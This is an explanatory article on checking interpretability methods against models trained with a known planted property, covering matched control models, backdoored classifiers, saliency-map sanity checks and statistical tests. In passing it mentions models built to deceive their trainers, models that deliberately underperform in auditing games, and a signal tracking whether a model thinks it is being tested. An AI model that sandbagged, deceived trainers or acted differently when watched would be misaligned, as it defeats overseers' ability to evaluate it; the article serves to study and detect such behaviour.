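# Testing interpretability claims with models trained to differ in one known way

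## Why explanations of neural networks are hard to check, and how planted properties help

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its weights are numbers that stay fixed after training, while its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each input. A large language model has billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next example. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds end with different weights.

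The people who train a network know the data and the training procedure, but not what the network has learned from them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what networks have learned. An interpretability method takes a trained model and produces a claim about what it has learned or why it gives an output.

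Interpretability claims take different forms. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input mattered to the output; for images, researchers often draw the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations, or holds a feature at a chosen value, and observes how the model's behaviour changes.

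### Why a wrong explanation can go unnoticed

Suppose a saliency map highlights the ears in a photograph that a network has labelled "dog". The map looks right mainly because a person would have looked at the ears. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. Anyone can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but to judge faithfulness they would have to already know the reasoning that the method is meant to reveal.

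In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some of the network's activations still correlated with whether a film review was favourable, and a probe could predict the answer with some success. The usual statistical correction removes correlations this weak, but it does not fix a deeper problem. A random network still passes along information about the words in its input, so a probe can find a property there that the network never computed.

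Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where in a text the feature was active. They used the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In many settings trained and random networks scored about the same, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. But features from random networks tended to respond to one particular word, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in the deeper layers. Heap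 and colleagues allow that the autoencoders may be correctly describing the simple structure that a random network inherits from its input, but in that case a high score is not evidence that anyone has found something the model learned.

Explanations written in fluent English are also hard to check. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from those words, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify the right activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. If so, accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

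A comparison with random weights catches methods whose results hardly depend on training. This is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes, because a method can pass it by explaining the trained network differently from the random one, even if both explanations are false. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable. That requires a network about which researchers already know a relevant fact.

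### A model that favours Italian food

One way to know a fact about a model is to train it into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) started from OLMo 2, a language model with about a billion weights whose training data are public. They fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of data) to make it favour Italian dishes when the conversation turned to food. Then they gave it 435 prompts about food and had another language model judge the answers. The behaviour rate, the share of prompts on which a model showed the preference, was 3.0% for the original OLMo model and 9.2% to 14.5% for the versions trained to have it. On 1,000 prompts about other things, the rate never rose above 0.5%. Most of the trained models' answers about food are therefore ordinary, and a person could chat with one of these models for some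 time without noticing the preference.

The taste for Italian food is a planted property, meaning a behaviour, belief, cue or backdoor that the experimenter deliberately puts into the training data. The resulting model is called a model organism because researchers train it to show a particular behaviour so that they can study it. Since they know what they planted, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. A researcher applies the method to the altered model and to one without the preference, and an investigator who does not know about the preference writes down what the results suggest. A guess of "Italian cuisine" for the altered model alone counts as a hit, the same guess for both models as a false alarm, and a guess about something else as a miss. The methods' hit rate depended heavily on how the preference had been put into the model.

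There are several ways to get it in. The most direct is to train on demonstrations, which are questions about food with answers that recommend, say, a risotto; training makes each word of such an answer more probable. Synthetic document fine-tuning works without examples of the behaviour. The model reads generated texts that describe or presuppose the property, which in this experiment included news articles, advertisements and résumés. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one of each pair marked as preferred. In the Italian-food pairs the two answers had the same content except that the preferred one brought in Italian food. Training then pushes up the quantity

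log [p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)],

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and p₀ the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The model learns from the contrast, so whatever the two answers share counts for little. Any of these becomes narrow fine-tuning when the further training concentrates on one behaviour.

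One kind of planted property is a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a classifier might identify road signs correctly unless they carry a small yellow sticker. Researchers call models trained with a backdoor "poisoned" and those trained without one "clean".

Putting a property into the data does not guarantee that the model learns it as intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on artificial images in which objects at the centre and objects at the edge were both meant to matter. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data by using the objects at the edge and ignoring the centre. A saliency map that left the centre dark would have been correct, but an answer key that assumed the network used both would have marked it wrong. The behaviour rate matters because it confirms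 that the Italian-food model has the preference, although it does not show how the network produces it.

The approach has several roots. In 2018, researchers retrained image classifiers on shuffled labels to see whether saliency maps would change. By then, security researchers were already poisoning networks to learn how to detect backdoors. The term "model organism", which biologists use for fruit flies and mice, entered AI safety with a 2023 proposal to deliberately produce dangerous failures in the lab, such as a model that deceives its trainers.

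### Which model to compare it with

The closest model to compare the Italian-food model with is its base model, the one it was fine-tuned from. The base model already exists, and the two models' weights are so similar that a researcher can run the same text through both and subtract one set of activations from the other. This is a form of model diffing, the study of a model by comparing its weights, activations or outputs with those of another. But fine-tuning changes more than the preference. Depending on the recipe, the Italian-food models based on OLMo had seen between 224 and 3,904 additional examples, each with its own subject, length and tone. If a method turns up "recipes" or "short, cheerful answers", it may have found a real difference that has nothing to do with Italy.

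A control model solves most of this problem. The experimenter repeats the training on similar data that lacks the property, keeping the questions about dinner and the amount of training the same but using answers that don't favour Italian food. The two models form a matched pair, meaning that their training was alike except that only one was exposed to the planted property. Differences between them come from the property or from chance. This method requires a second training run and some judgement about what counts as "similar", because the experimenter has to replace the Italian dishes in the answers with other dishes.

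Szablewski and colleagues made one version of the Italian-food model by rewriting about 1.2% of the 378,301 preference pairs in OLMo's own DPO stage. The proper control for that version is a rerun of the stage on the original pairs. They compared all their models with both such a rerun and the common ancestor from before DPO. Steering often gave roughly similar results in both comparisons, as did activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The results differed widely for the logit lens, which translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. So for at least some methods, the score depends on which two models are compared as well as on the method.

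An independently trained model is a much looser comparison, because it started from different random weights and another developer may have trained it on different data. Two such networks can do the same job but store the same information in different places, so subtracting their activations number by number is meaningless. The planted property is also only one of many differences between them. Often, though, no closer comparison is available. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger and suspects a backdoor does not have the clean original, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference model either. A single pair of independently trained models would prove very little, but a researcher who trains many clean and many poisoned models can look for what separates the two groups.

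### Other sources of known answers

With a planted property, the experimenter knows the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. Some researchers build the mechanism too. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled network, one layer marks every x with a 1, an attention head averages the marks up to that position, and every intermediate value has a label. Because the mechanism is known, researchers can reject any explanation of the network that differs from it.

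Zhang and colleagues did something similar for images, with a network that counts pixels of given colours. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, its detector computes

ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2),

where each I is 1 if the value matches the target colour and 0 if it does not, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 only when all three values match. Every pixel in a patch of that colour adds the same amount to the count, so a saliency map that singles out a few of them is in error.

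The main weakness of compiled networks is that they don't resemble trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) attributes the readability of such weights to the compiler rather than to anything the network learned in training. A method could do well on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones, whose weights are harder to read. Lindner and colleagues themselves treat success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". They also found that when they used training to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly but encoded the target positions differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

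As a compromise, Gupta and colleagues trained 86 networks to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised a network if its output did not change as expected from the circuit, or if parts outside the circuit affected the result. *Pando* (2026) comes closer to ordinary language models by fine-tuning a model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. The decision rule depends on at most four of those facts. The experimenter knows which facts should matter, but not how the model represents the rule.

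Writing weights directly has recently become much easier. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write networks' weights without any training. The networks reached 100% accuracy on 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, but did less well on language. The best network for telling favourable from unfavourable sentences relied on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation, and at recognising paraphrases the agent's networks did worse than always giving the most common answer. A hand-written network that can hold a conversation about dinner and show a slight preference for Italian food is still a long way off.

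Interventions can test an explanation without a second model. Šekrst and Geld describe the standard example, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and from there at "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong. This is good evidence about the model of interest, and a planted property in another model cannot replace it. However, the method is slow because each prompt takes a great deal of human work.

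Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. A researcher may therefore switch off a part that matters and see no change because another part takes over. A successful intervention can also fit more than one explanation. Šekrst and Geld discuss a signal that researchers interpret as a model's belief that it is being tested. Steering and prompt edits moved the signal in the expected direction, but they would have done the same if the signal only tracked whether a prompt looked artificial. A researcher who had planted only one of these properties would at least know which one went into the data.

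## What a difference between two models can show

Training a matched pair of models and applying an interpretability method to both is a controlled experiment, much like a drug trial. One model gets training that plants the property, the control model gets matching training that doesn't, and the outcome is the method's output for each model.

Write M(d, s, r) for the model that comes out of training on data d with random seed s and recipe r. The recipe covers everything else the researcher decides, such as the base model, the kind of training and the number of steps. The dataset d₁ contains the planted property and d₀ does not. E is a score for the explanation. It could be 1 if the explanation names the property and 0 if it doesn't, or it could be the share of a saliency map that falls on a watermark. The effect of the property on the explanation is then

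average over s of [ E(M(d₁, s, r)) − E(M(d₀, s, r)) ].

E has to use the same question for both models, so that a method that always answered "this model likes Italian food" would have an effect of zero.

A researcher can train two models from the same seed, with and without the change being tested, which removes some of the chance from the comparison. But once the training data differ by even one document, the weights differ slightly, and every later training step starts from different weights. The difference within one pair is therefore partly due to chance, which is why the formula averages over seeds.

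### Keeping everything else equal

The two datasets should differ only in the property, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a method for explaining networks that diagnose skin cancer. The method uses an image generator to strengthen or weaken one clinical feature of a skin lesion, such as its pigmentation or a blue-whitish veil over it, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. For the test, they trained classifiers to recognise a single feature, so that they would know the right answer.

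For the veil, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to separate images with high veil scores from images with low ones. Few images had a clear veil, with only 41 of 33,126 reaching 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in the structure of the blood vessels. When they ran their method, turning up the vessels or the pigmentation moved the classifier's output by 4.9 units each, and turning up the veil moved it by 1.2. By the rule they had fixed in advance, the method had failed. But they were probably wrong to expect the classifier to rely mainly on the veil, since the blood vessels differed more between the two groups. The generator was also poor at changing the veil without changing other things, so this one case can't settle whether the method works.

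Rahman and colleagues then built new training sets from pairs of images that differed strongly in one feature and hardly at all in the other six. With these, the method identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers, which covered four features that the generator could change fairly well. The veil was not one of them. A flawed test can pass a bad method as well as fail a good one. A rival method, which looks for features as directions in the activations, had passed the flawed veil test. Rahman and colleagues call that pass circular, because the rival method took its examples of veils from the same scores as the classifier and so shared their errors.

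Researchers can also balance only the features they measure. When a second network scored the features in the new training sets, some that were supposed to be equal differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations. Similarly, in text, a document that gives a false oven temperature may include two paragraphs defending it, while its truthful counterpart just states the number, so a method could detect the defensive tone rather than the false claim.

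The training method matters as well as the data. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that researchers had trained in different ways to hold false beliefs about baking cakes. Both showed the beliefs at a rate of 71%, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other got stuck repeating itself. With the logit lens, cake-related words appeared more often in the model that answered normally. If training damages one model and not the other, the damage alone can change what an interpretability method finds, even when both models show the trained behaviour at the same rate.

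Instead of repeating the training, researchers sometimes test one model on many questions, which takes much less compute. *CleanScore* (2026), a study of how to detect that a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, describes one such experiment. The researchers trained a model on some of the questions, kept 100 others back, and measured how much more the scores changed on the first group than on the second. The held-back questions serve as the control, so no second model is necessary. But except where the researchers repeated the training with new seeds, the error bars reflect only which questions were sampled, not how much results vary between training runs. They also don't account for the possibility that training on some questions improves scores on the rest.

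### Checking that the model learned the property

The formula compares datasets, but an interpretability method can only find what is in the model. AttributionLab's network reached 100% accuracy without using the objects at the centre. It had only one training image per class. The first image showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second showed a disc in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either the central object or the edge object is enough to tell the images apart, so training does not reward a network for using both.

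Zhang and colleagues then cut each image in two, so that one piece contained the central object and the other the edge object. The network got both edge images right but only one of the two central images, which is no better than guessing. They concluded that it ignored the centre, but this is slightly stronger than two test images can support, because the central object might still have added to the network's confidence when both objects were present. The network clearly didn't need the central object, though, so even a perfect method might have shown no difference between this network and one trained without that object.

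Many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this effect in an existing test. The test's designers had paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and assumed that an accurate classifier must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those images, and it did well when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal.

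Their solution is to spoil every other cue. Suppose the planted property is a watermark on X-rays. They keep each original label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add the watermark according to the new label. A model that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r),

which is a coin toss when r = 0.5. If a model reaches 95% on a reasonably large test set, it must be using the watermark. The price is some realism, because at r = 0.5 the watermark is the only useful thing in the image, whereas an accidental cue in real data usually competes with genuine ones.

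Such a guarantee is rarely possible with language models, so researchers measure behaviour instead. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring it both with and without the feature meant to trigger it. They trained one model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily when the patient is a woman. A model that diagnosed arthritis in everybody would pass a test on female patients without having learned the bias. When researchers compare several models with planted behaviours, they should also match the rates of those behaviours, since a stronger habit is easier to find.

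### Keeping the judge blind

A judge deciding whether an explanation names the property is more likely to see it there if they already know what it is. Szablewski and colleagues had their investigator guess the property blind only for steering and activation oracles. For the logit lens, a judge who knew the property marked which of the 100 most probable words were relevant.

Telling each judge which topic to look for makes the test easier to pass, because nobody has to work out what the words have in common. To see how many "relevant" words turn up by accident, Szablewski and colleagues gave each judge words from the wrong models. For example, the judge for submarines marked words from the models that favour Italian food. Many of the logit lens scores were no higher than this background level.

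*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, mentions in passing a practical difficulty with human auditors, who can't take part again once they have been told the answer. A language model with no memory of earlier audits can examine sixty models and start each audit equally uninformed.

### Five claims of rising strength

Even a well-run comparison supports only some conclusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways interpretability results go wrong, including measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, looked for this problem in 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on whether one reads verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims or just as the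 field's usual wording. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

For comparisons between models, it helps to separate five claims.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The method fails to track the property | Proof that the model learned the property, and enough models for a real difference to show |
| The method detects a difference | Scores further apart than chance would put them |
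| The difference comes from the property and not from training as such | A control model trained on similar data |
| The explanation names the mechanism | An intervention inside the model, and a comparable intervention that should not work |
| The result holds for other models | Repeats with other properties, recipes and base models |

A method's failure is the easiest result to establish because one counterexample can be enough. Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models if its explanations score at least some threshold γ on every model in the class. One score below γ therefore refutes the claim that a method is faithful, though no number of passes proves it. Planting a property makes a miss informative, because a method that finds nothing in an ordinary model may have had nothing to find.

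A researcher who claims that a method detects a difference has to know how large the measured differences are when there is nothing to detect. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so the labels had no connection with the images. Their method still produced statistically significant responses and ranked the clinical features by importance. After Rahman and colleagues put all the classifiers on a common scale, those with a known target could be distinguished only by the size of the response.

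The scale mattered a great deal. The first test used only one classifier with shuffled labels, and its largest response was 0.023 times the typical value for the real melanoma classifiers, far below the limit of 0.25. But that classifier's output barely changed for any image. Adjusting for this raised the ratio to 0.47, above the limit.

A random or meaningless model is only one possible comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests others that are easy to produce, such as a network with a single block of weights reset or a checkpoint from halfway through training. Each comparison tests something different. For a planted property, the usual question is whether the method responds to the property or to the training used to plant it.

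### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A researcher has twenty small base models, trained the same way from different random seeds. The researcher fine-tunes two copies of each, one on documents that say cakes should bake at 450°F and the other, its control, on the same documents with the correct 350°F. A language model with no memory of earlier audits acts as the auditor. It applies the same interpretability method to all sixty models in random order and guesses what is unusual about each. A judge, who does not know which model a guess is about, marks the guess correct if it mentions false beliefs about baking.

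| Models | Guesses marked correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Control | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Base | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The method shows a gap of 65 percentage points between the models trained on the false temperature and the base models, but a gap of 30 points between the same trained models and the control models. The first comparison makes the method look excellent, but 35 of its 65 points appear whether or not the documents contain the false temperature, so those points come from fine-tuning on texts about cake.

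An auditor could "correctly" find a false belief in a model that doesn't have one, because fine-tuning on hundreds of baking documents pushes a model's activations towards baking in general. The method turns up words like "oven" and "recipe" in fine-tuned models both with and without the false belief. An auditor who knows that researchers like to plant false beliefs then guesses that the model has one about baking. The base model never saw the documents, so the auditor doesn't get this clue from it.

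In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model work out what other models had learned in fine-tuning. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, it answered "technical culinary instruction", with an emphasis on scientific cooking terms. The published excerpt contains none of the false beliefs, yet the grader gave the answer 3 out of 5. The answer for a control model trained on accurate recipes could have earned the same grade.

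The researcher could count a guess only if the auditor says that the oven is too hot. Another option is to tell the auditor that the documents were about baking and ask whether they were true or false, in which case guessing gives 50%. The 65 points are a fair measure for someone who wants to know what a model was fine-tuned on, but only the 30 points count for someone who wants to know whether the method can tell a false belief from a true one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) took the second approach in a test with models that deliberately underperform. It included a harmless model with the same odd habits of speech as one of the underperforming models, to provoke false alarms.

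The 30 points may also be luck. Each planted model has a control that started from the same base model, so the researcher can go through the results pair by pair. In 7 pairs the auditor named the false belief for both models, and in 5 for neither. These 12 pairs give no indication either way. Of the remaining 8, the auditor named it only for the planted model in 7 and only for the control in 1. If the false temperature made no difference, each of the 8 would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

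p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 18/256 ≈ 0.07.

This is the exact two-sided sign test. A result of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the example gives some reason, though not a firm one, to think that the method responds to the false belief. The same test against the base models gives p below 0.001, which is strong evidence for a much less interesting claim. With 40 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 14 to 2 and p would fall to 0.004.

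More pairs of this kind would all concern the same false belief and set of documents. Rahman and colleagues faced the same limit with their 16 successful classifiers, which came in groups of four. Classifiers in each group shared training images and differed only in seed or architecture. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat them as correlated repeats and count clinical features instead of classifiers.

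### Naming the mechanism

If the researcher trains the extra models and the result holds up, it shows that planting the false belief changes what the auditor writes. The experiment doesn't show that the auditor has found the part of the network that produces the wrong temperature, because it changed the training data and didn't alter anything inside the finished models.

Joshi and colleagues sort such questions using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether an activation tends to be high when the model refuses a request. The middle rung covers interventions, which show whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the activation had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify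 a claim on a higher one.

A matched pair is an intervention on the training data, so it supports claims about the effect of the data. A claim about mechanism requires intervening on the activations. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another run. If the output changes, those activations are enough to change it, but the model may not need them if it has several pathways available.

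*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that an intervention needs its own control. The experiment gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. When asked to explain their choice, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the hint still affected the computation that produced the explanation.

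In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the hinted answer almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and interfering with it had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. Many researchers would have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh went on to fit a second direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it could not represent the hint. It reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The quantity of interest is

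specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀),

where Δ(I_C) is the effect of the real intervention and Δ(I₀) that of the scrambled one. Most of the original effect came from disturbing the model in roughly the right place, whatever the disturbance meant.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests on these three models did not establish a role for the hint, since it might work through an untested route. One test succeeded in a fourth model, but the real and scrambled interventions had changed the activations by different amounts, which might explain the result.

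In the baking example, a researcher who believes that a certain feature carries the false temperature could switch it off and see whether the model goes back to answering 350°F. Switching off another, equally active baking feature should leave the answer at 450°F. If both have the same effect, the researcher has found a way to disrupt what the model says about baking but hasn't identified the mechanism behind the false belief.

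Results from one base model don't automatically carry over to another. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same false beliefs about cakes in two base models, OLMo and Gemma, with the same set of training methods. The methods that left the beliefs easiest to find differed between the two models. Experiments on OLMo alone could not have revealed this, however many seeds and control models they included.

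## Feature attributions tested on classifiers trained with altered data

Purpose-trained networks make it easy to test saliency maps for image classifiers, because a researcher who knows which pixels a network uses also knows which pixels the map should highlight. Several groups ran such tests between 2018 and 2022. They reached different conclusions, partly because some test designs constrain what the network learns much more than others.

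The simplest map is the gradient. For an image x and the score S(x) that the network gives to a class, the gradient ∂S/∂x shows for each pixel how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Gradient × input multiplies this by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank baseline x₀ and the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

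(x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it computes the gradient backwards through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer (the last layer that keeps track of position in the image), so its maps are coarse.

### Shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). One network learned from the true labels and the other from the same images with the labels shuffled, so a picture of a 7 might be labelled 3. Each network trained until it classified more than 95% of its training images correctly. The network with shuffled labels could only do this by memorising the labels, and it did no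 better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the two networks' saliency maps for the same test images. If a method's maps don't change in this data randomisation test, they can't show how the images relate to their labels.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the areas that GradCAM highlighted became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation did worse. Its maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person would probably have found them convincing. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit stayed clearly visible.

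Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a map in the shape of the digit even if the gradient is random. The background pixels in MNIST have the value 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is.

Adebayo and colleagues also replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. The guided backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network.

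A saliency map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one may still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map might highlight the digit for both networks. The task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

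Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. They put a digit and a geometric shape in the same image, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks. In the images with two objects, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label.

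Yona and Greenfeld made this argument about the test with random weights, but it applies to shuffled labels too, since a network that memorises MNIST images can use only the digit. Their defence of guided backpropagation is not very strong because it rests on example maps judged by eye, the practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The randomisation tests show that guided backpropagation can be insensitive to large changes in a network, but they don't show that any particular map is wrong. To show that, a researcher needs two networks whose correct maps differ in a known way.

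### Two tasks on the same pictures

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They paired each of ten kinds of object with each of ten kinds of scene and made 1,000 images per pair. Starting from the same pretrained network, they trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. A pasted dog should matter much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier.

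To check this, Yang and Kim removed either the object or the scene and measured each classifier's accuracy. Guessing would give 10%.

| Classifier | Whole image | Object on grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

They then scaled every map to values between 0 and 1 and calculated G, the average score inside the object's outline over all correctly classified images. The model contrast score is

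MCS = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier).

A method that assigned zero to every pixel would have a contrast score of zero, even though its maps for the scene classifier alone would look perfect.

TCAV had the highest contrast. It measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and it doesn't draw a map. GradCAM's contrast was nearly as high. SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient, while guided backpropagation changed little between networks.

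The ranking of methods depended on the measure, though. Yang and Kim also pasted a dog into scenes and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same with and without it. Most methods still gave the dog much higher scores than the patch of scene it covered, in over 80% of the images. GradCAM and the plain gradient made this error less often, even though the plain gradient had a low contrast score.

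In another experiment, Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers on data in which between one and all ten kinds of scene contained a dog. The dog is a useful clue when it appears only in bamboo forests, and becomes less useful as it appears in more kinds of scene. TCAV and GradCAM followed this decline in the dog's importance most closely. The decline was less gradual than one would expect from the design. Removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six kinds of scene contained dogs, and by almost nothing when seven or more did. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a method can distinguish classifiers that rely on the dog from those that don't.

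Zhou and colleagues make two criticisms of this work. First, they argue that a network trained on complete scenes has never seen an object on plain grey, so it may fail because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because it ignores objects. This matters little for the main comparison, where every object was equally common in every scene and so could not have helped the scene classifier. Second, they argue that in the experiment with the varying number of dogs, a classifier can recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo alone, so it need not use a dog that appears only there.

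### Forcing the network to use the cue

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) also used an optional cue in its test with dogs and birds on different backgrounds. The background alone was enough for 97% accuracy, and most methods highlighted it. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a map that highlights only the background is still ambiguous, because the hole in the background has the shape of the animal. Their remedy for optional cues is to randomise the labels before adding the cue.

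They also noticed that a network can use the absence of a cue. Suppose that positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could call an image negative because the top edge is empty, in which case a map that highlights the empty edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region where a cue could have appeared. For each map they calculate

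Attr% = (sum of |score| in those regions) / (sum of |score| in the whole image).

They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random and one of five cues added to the positive images: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. In 70% of the runs, the network reached more than 95% accuracy on new images, so it must have relied almost entirely on the cue. Attr% should then be close to 100%, but no method came near this consistently. SHAP, which builds on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, did best, averaging 69% when the cue's region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would give about 40%.

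The methods detected the network's reliance on a watermark more easily in images that had one than in images that didn't. One likely reason is that some methods work by hiding parts of the image. LIME, for instance, hides patches and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. Hiding patches can remove a watermark but can't easily add one. A method that does well on positive images may therefore give a misleading map when a user asks why the network called an image negative.

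In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r, so that the bird became useful again as r rose from 0.5 to 1. No single answer is then correct, but the game-theoretic rule, called the Shapley value, sets a limit. It averages what the cue adds to the accuracy on its own and what it adds when the bird is already available. For a perfect classifier the cue's value is

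½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)],

where a is the accuracy from the bird alone, which is at most r. Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the cue's share as 1.5 − a, or at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.7, for example, the cue should get at least 80% of the score. With watermarks, SHAP's share for the cue fell as r rose, as it should. With the other cues it showed no such trend, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

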